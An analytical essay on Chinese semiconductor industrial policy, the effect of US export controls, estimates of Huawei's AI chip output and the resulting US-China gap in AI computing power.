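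Beijing has responded by giving more orders. Suppose a foundry has to choose between a foreign tool and a Chinese one at the same price, and the Chinese one would ruin an extra ¥30 million worth of chips a year. The government could pay the foundry ¥30 million to use the Chinese tool, and the foundry's accounts would show a subsidy. Or it could order the foundry to buy the Chinese tool without compensation. The cost would be the same, but it would appear only as lower profit, so anyone adding up subsidies would miss it.

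A fall in recorded subsidies is therefore poor evidence that China is spending less on self-sufficiency. It is also hard to show that mandates have offset the fall, because the evidence for them comes mostly from policy documents, which record what Beijing told firms to do but not how far they complied or what it cost them. DiPippo and colleagues leave open whether the new approach is more efficient or just a growing set of "unfunded obligations".

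Centralisation may also do harm. The three authors cite research suggesting that tighter control under Xi has made local governments more obedient but less willing to experiment, causing measurable economic losses. They argue that wasteful competition between provinces also produced the speed and low costs that made Chinese electric vehicles and solar panels competitive, and that Beijing may struggle to remove the waste without losing the benefits. This danger seems smaller for advanced foundries, because a leading-edge plant is so expensive, and engineers and tools so scarce, that ten competing cities are more likely to produce ten failures like Hongxin than a stronger SMIC. The danger could be greater in chip design and toolmaking, where more small firms can afford to try.

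### Whether export controls speed up self-sufficiency

Some critics of export controls think the controls defeat their own purpose. A Chinese foundry that can buy the best foreign tool has little reason to buy a worse Chinese one. If Washington blocks the foreign tool, the Chinese toolmaker gains a customer, along with the revenue and experience it needs to improve.

DiPippo and colleagues support part of this argument. They write that China had long wanted to depend less on foreign technology, but that the 2018 ban on selling American components to the telecoms company ZTE and the later restrictions on Huawei made the goal urgent. They also counted phrases in Chinese academic journals and found that the use of terms for self-reliance grew faster between 2015 and 2025 than the use of terms for any of the 12 other policy goals they tracked. These counts are evidence of priorities rather than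 results, and Chinese scholars often write about whatever the leadership is promoting.

Huawei is the clearest example of export controls creating demand for a Chinese supplier. Without the controls, Huawei would have had little reason to leave TSMC for SMIC, a worse foundry.

China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the 2022 export controls. A 2006 national science plan made semiconductors one of its 16 large projects, the Big Fund dates from 2014, and Beijing announced its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Export controls cannot have started the drive, though they may have sped it up. The Big Fund's growth after 2018 and again after 2022 is consistent with that, but a programme that was already expanding would also be expected to grow.

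Chinese firms also reacted to the controls by buying more foreign equipment, at least at first. Imports of chipmaking tools rose sharply in mid-2023, and Bloomberg was still reporting record stockpiling in October 2024. Foundries that have stockpiled foreign machines have less need to buy Chinese ones. The pressure to buy Chinese tools should be strongest where foreign ones are completely cut off, as with EUV, but those are also the hardest tools to make substitutes for.

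Part of the disagreement comes from the word "self-sufficiency". A country that loses access to imports becomes more self-sufficient almost automatically, even if its chips get worse. DiPippo and colleagues note that replacing foreign advanced semiconductors still means accepting lower performance and higher costs. They also worry that buyers under orders will reward political compliance over quality, which would weaken the pressure on Chinese suppliers to improve.

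DiPippo has argued that American pressure made self-sufficiency a higher priority, but he does not seem to have said whether the controls speed up China's chip industry more than they slow it down. Allen has been more definite, writing for CSIS that controls "can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them".

### Chips and the Made in China 2025 scorecards

Made in China 2025 set out ten priority sectors in which China wanted to become more self-sufficient and competitive. In October 2024 Bloomberg judged the plan largely a success. Of 13 technologies its researchers tracked, China led the world in five (solar panels, drones, graphene, high-speed rail and electric vehicles) and was catching up fast in seven others. Only the leads in high-speed rail and electric vehicles were new since 2015. Bloomberg named advanced semiconductors as the key area where China had not caught up,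 and attributed this partly to the export controls that Japan and the Netherlands had joined.

This research may not be an independent check on DiPippo's views. Bloomberg Economics, where he worked before RAND, did it with Bloomberg Intelligence. The podcast that presented the results did not name the researchers. DiPippo and colleagues also cite a Bloomberg article from the same week in their conclusion.

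The USCC's *U.S.-China Economic and Trade Relations (Year in Review)* (2025), from a commission that advises Congress, describes a "two-speed economy" in terms close to DiPippo's, with growth under pressure while the Party's priority industries still receive plentiful support and capital. This fits DiPippo's account if "plentiful" includes state funds, loans and mandates, because cash subsidies had been falling for three years by then.

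DiPippo and colleagues conclude that industrial policy contributed meaningfully but unevenly to China's technological rise. They think it helped most once a product was commercially viable and larger production brought costs down, as with batteries and solar panels. They also caution that Beijing often increases support for industries that are already doing well, which makes the policy look more effective than it is. The three technologies in which China already led in 2015 fit that pattern. Advanced chips are a harder test of industrial policy because China started behind and cannot buy some of the necessary machines.

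A scorecard of market leadership also omits the economic losses involved in gaining it. Rhodium Group, a research firm, concluded in a 2025 report on state-owned companies that the state's advance "has sapped China's productivity". The IMF estimated that industrial policy had lowered economy-wide productivity by about 1.2% by keeping money and workers in less efficient uses. In 2026 the OECD attributed about 60% of the market share gained by expanding Chinese firms to subsidies, compared with 22% for expanding firms worldwide. It found no significant accompanying improvement in productivity or profits.

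## How much computing power China has for AI

State support strengthens Chinese AI only if developers end up with more computing power. In *Full Stack*, a RAND report, Chan, DiPippo and colleagues expected Chinese policy to speed up progress in AI, but found that US-led controls on chips and chipmaking machines were limiting the compute available to Chinese developers. Compute was still limited in late 2026. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output of AI accelerators was at most a few percent of Nvidia's, and Chinese firms got much of their compute from American chips that they bought, smuggled or rented.

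### What the state can and cannot fix

Beijing supports every layer of the AI stack, but Chan and colleagues credited most of the industry's growth to private technology firms. In a newsletter summary, *China's AI industrial policy*, Chan (2025) added that Chinese policymakers wanted an industry that would raise productivity across the economy and survive further American sanctions. They were less focused than companies such as DeepSeek on winning a race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. China could achieve the policymakers' goals with much less compute than the United States.

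Beijing has tried to get more out of its scarce chips by pooling them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that shares computing power between regions much as a grid shares electricity. The target was more than 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) by 2025. *China's AI development model*, from the German think tank MERICS, presents the network as an attempt to offset China's weakness in chips with its strength in infrastructure. The network draws on renewable energy in the western provinces. Chan reported, however, that some of the data centres were poorly built and that China's capacity still lagged far behind America's.

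Local governments caused some of the waste. According to *Forum*, a discussion of the new five-year plan by Stanford University's DigiChina project, they raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking the power supply or whether anyone would use them. The plan gives central planners more say over where capacity goes.

Cities and provinces also issue vouchers that start-ups can use to rent computing time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) put their typical value at $140,000 to $200,000, though Zhejiang province offered up to ¥8 million. At Huawei's prices in September 2026, ¥8 million would buy about 32 of its newer accelerator cards. That many cards would be useful to a small company adapting an existing model, but far too few to train a leading one.

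In a newsletter about the report, RAND listed three areas where state support could help: domestic chips and their supply chain, electricity for data centres, and talent. Chan and colleagues were more pessimistic about the first, because even massive support cannot easily replace foreign chips and machines. They also wrote that AI developers face a trade-off between using their limited compute and engineers to train better models now and using some of those resources to switch to Chinese chips that Washington cannot cut off.

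### From a working chip to usable compute

A working die from SMIC still has to go through several steps before it can train a model. The first is packaging, which joins the processor to its memory and sometimes to a second processor. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, consists of two 910B processors in one package. If the packaging fails, working dies are wasted.

The package also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data. A processor with too little HBM sits idle much of the time. Huawei then has to connect the packages, because training a large model takes thousands of accelerators. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 processors across twelve racks with optical connections, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design for up to 8,192. Linking more chips makes up for weaker ones but uses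 more electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* put CloudMatrix's power draw at nearly four times that of a comparable Nvidia system. China can probably meet this demand, since its government is good at supplying electricity.

Software is a further obstacle, because most AI developers wrote their code for Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reported that Chinese companies had begun running strong models on Huawei and Cambricon chips and training some on domestic hardware. Training a model is harder than running a finished one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, noted in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Huawei's chips were prone to defects and scattered among many developers, which makes large training runs harder.

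The step that limits Huawei's output has changed over time, starting with the foundry. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei's 2019 Ascend chip, made by TSMC, was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world. After losing TSMC, Huawei produced no AI chips until 2024, by his account, and many of the 910B dies it then used came illegally from TSMC rather than from SMIC.

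Memory then became the tighter limit. Huawei could buy foreign HBM until Washington cut off exports in December 2024, and it has since drawn on a stockpile. McGuire called HBM Huawei's "number one constraint" in 2025, and Epoch AI still considered it the key bottleneck in 2026. Rising prices also suggest that memory is scarce. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, said Huawei had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than ¥250,000.

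Huawei now ships its own HBM, but Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, noted that Huawei has not named the manufacturer and that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that Huawei would soon disclose a design with twice the data-pin density of the Korean firms' current products. More pins let memory move more data at once, but the design cannot relieve a shortage until a factory can make it in volume.

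### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

In 2025 the US Commerce Department said that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg then reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend chips in 2026, about double the 2025 level. McGuire thought the two figures were broadly consistent, since about 300,000 chips in 2025 is not far from 200,000. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, cites a reported figure of 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips for 2026.

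SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a figure many times higher, but that figure is the number of Ascend dies SMIC could produce if it used all its advanced capacity for them.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in 2025 | AI chips Huawei could make |
| Bloomberg | 600,000 in 2026 | Ascend chips Huawei planned to make |
| Perry World House | 750,000 in 2026 | Huawei's newest AI chips |
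| SemiAnalysis | Tens of millions a year | Dies, if SMIC made nothing else at 7nm and below |

Analysts also disagree about SMIC's capacity. SemiAnalysis estimated 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Both this estimate and the earlier forecast from Allen's sources are far above the output Nikkei reported, though SemiAnalysis may have meant installed capacity and Nikkei actual production.

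Estimates of chip output can differ widely even when they assume the same number of wafers. At Nikkei's upper limit of 20,000 wafers a month, with about 60 large dies on each, SMIC could make 14.4 million dies a year. Under McGuire's generous assumptions, half the wafers go to AI chips, 30% of dies work and 75% survive packaging, which leaves about 1.6 million accelerators with one die each. Under his pessimistic assumptions, the shares are 25%, 10% and 50%, which leaves 180,000. Both totals would halve if each accelerator used two dies, as the 910C does, so the full range is 90,000 to 1.6 million. This range doesn't account for any shortage of memory.

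Commerce's number is therefore compatible with SMIC having fairly large capacity. SemiAnalysis was describing what the foundry could produce, but Huawei cannot sell a die without memory, so SemiAnalysis's number is compatible with a small supply of finished accelerators. Both sides also had reasons to stress the figures they did. US officials wanted to show that the controls worked, and McGuire complained that American chip companies had an incentive to exaggerate Huawei's strength, because Washington was deciding which chips they could sell to China by comparing those chips with the best Chinese ones.

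### Working out the gap

Computing power is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each and by the share in effective use. It is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia AI chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert a chip to this unit by dividing its peak operations per second by the H100's, using the same short number format for both.

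Epoch AI rates Huawei's Ascend 950 at about half an H100. David Feith, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times Huawei's best, which works out to 2.5 to 4 H100s. McGuire cited a figure from Nvidia's chief executive of 5 million chips produced in 2025 and expected 7 to 8 million in 2027, so 6 million is a reasonable guess for 2026. The table uses the lower performance figure for Nvidia and treats every chip as the company's best.

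| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2026 | 750,000 | 6 million |
| Performance per chip (H100 = 1) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Output in H100-equivalents | 375,000 | 15 million |
| Share in effective use (illustration) | 28% | 60% |
| Effective output | 105,000 | 9 million |

Huawei produces 2.5% as much computing power as Nvidia before the adjustment for use, and about 1.2% as much after it. The adjustment is the weakest part of the estimate. It uses Chinese and American cloud utilization rates that DigiChina took from a Chinese state-backed think tank, and these cover cloud computing in general rather than AI chips. If the two rates were equal, the estimate would stay at 2.5%.

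Other analysts got similar results. Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026. The Institute for Progress, whose estimates Feith cited, put Huawei at 1% to 2% of American production. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire deliberately assumed that Huawei would make far more chips than anyone had reported: 800,000 in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's computing power still fell relative to Nvidia's, from 5% to 4% to 2%, because Nvidia's chips were improving much faster.

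Sources disagree somewhat about performance per chip. Tom's Hardware placed the Ascend 950PR between the H100 and its successor, the H200, a rating that would at least double Huawei's total in the table. But that comparison relies partly on a number format that the older Nvidia chips do not support, and doubling the total would only bring Huawei to 5%. Peak operations also don't measure memory speed, where McGuire expected Nvidia to be four to eight times ahead.

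Huawei's largest sites are small for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's Ascend data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

The gap in compute is narrower than the gap in chip production. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compared the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including foreign chips and rented capacity, and estimated that the United States would have six or seven times as much in 2027. Because China makes only a fortieth as many chips as the United States, much of the compute available to its firms must come from abroad.

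### Nvidia chips, bought, smuggled and rented

Since 2022 Washington has repeatedly changed which Nvidia chips Chinese customers may buy. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections but nearly the same processing power. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, blocked this workaround. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) judged chips mainly by processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory, making it better at running models than training them.

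The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer, but by then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying it. McGuire suspected this was a bargaining tactic. He argued that Chinese demand was large enough for the government to guarantee a buyer for every domestic chip and still import Nvidia's.

The US went further in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips, opening the way for the H200. According to the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, and buyers had to screen for unauthorised remote users. In November Reuters reported, in a headline listed by CFR, that a House committee had counted approvals for nearly 900,000 AI chips in six months.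 An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100. If all the approved chips were H200s and reached China, they would supply more than twice as much compute as Huawei's 2026 output in the table. But approved chips may not all be delivered, and Beijing has been pressing for domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand.

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that Chinese-headquartered firms needed a licence to buy advanced chips even for their offices abroad, as they had since 2023. But a Chinese developer could still rent time in someone else's data centre in Malaysia, because the controls applied to moving hardware and not to using it remotely.

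Smuggling and renting sometimes involved the same companies. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and US investigators also suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List on November 23.

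By then the US had also restricted renting. BIS (2026) said that its new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip controls. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, from November 19 a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The unit multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Small customers can keep renting, but companies train leading models on more chips than that.

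Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

Rhodium Group estimated that closing off remote access and smuggling and withdrawing the H200 licences would double the gap in 2027, from six times to twelve. That implies that these three sources would otherwise supply about half of the compute available to Chinese firms. Under this strict enforcement, the gap in 2030 would be 17 times if China's domestic chip production grew slowly and five times if it grew fast. If Washington instead let Chinese firms rent compute through large American cloud companies, Rhodium expected a gap of three to five times by 2030. It thought the most likely outcome was an inconsistent mixture of the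 two policies.

### Whether the gap decides who leads

Developers with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim, who led RAND's work on compute, expected Chinese models to match American ones soon. Because of these advantages, he thought America's larger stock of chips would matter more for economic growth and technological leadership than how the two countries' best models compared. One good training run is enough to give a country a strong model, but running that model all day for millions of people and companies takes far more compute.

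DeepSeek is the best-known counterexample. The Chinese company reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of processing on H800 chips, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The model came close to the best American ones of the time. Training was cheap partly because the model used only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, for each piece of text. The $5.6 million excluded earlier research and failed experiments, but DeepSeek still showed that a good team could do a great deal with a few thousand restricted chips.

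In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) found that other Chinese labs had narrowed the performance gap despite serious compute constraints. Luong attributed part of this to the open release of their models, which outside developers adopt and improve. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China was running several AI races at once and focusing more than the United States on efficiency, adoption and robots.

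In late 2026 the best Chinese open models were some months behind the strongest public American ones. Leading American labs also had better unreleased models, so the true lag was probably longer. A lag of months is small for a country with perhaps a sixth of the compute, which suggests that compute alone does not decide who has the best model. The lag fits the forecast in *Full Stack* that China would probably remain "at least a close second place".

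However, efficiency makes up for less of the compute gap than it first appears to. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, so its success is little evidence of what Chinese labs could do with Huawei's alone. Efficient methods also spread, especially when their inventors publish them. If a Chinese lab with a sixth of an American rival's compute learns to get three times as much from each chip, it has half the rival's effective compute, but only until the rival adopts the same method. McGuire conceded that China might concentrate its chips on one company and keep it competitive for a year or two, while the rest of its AI industry had too few. Chan and colleagues found in *Full Stack* that China was allocating its AI chips inefficiently, which gives some reason to doubt that it could do even this.

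Rhodium Group cautioned in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* against fixating on the sources of America's current lead, because China will compete where it is strong. Cheap models in factories and consumer products may need far less compute than frontier research.

The disagreement has recently turned to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group said fully automated improvement was not yet possible but might be near. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls argue that the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power before then, because a lab whose AI does the research can turn extra chips directly into faster progress. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others regard self-improvement as an ordinary step in AI development, and warn that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance sooner. Both camps have commercial interests,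 since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia wants to sell to them. Chinese developers can probably keep following a few months behind if improvement is gradual, but if it accelerates sharply, a lead of a few months could become impossible to close.
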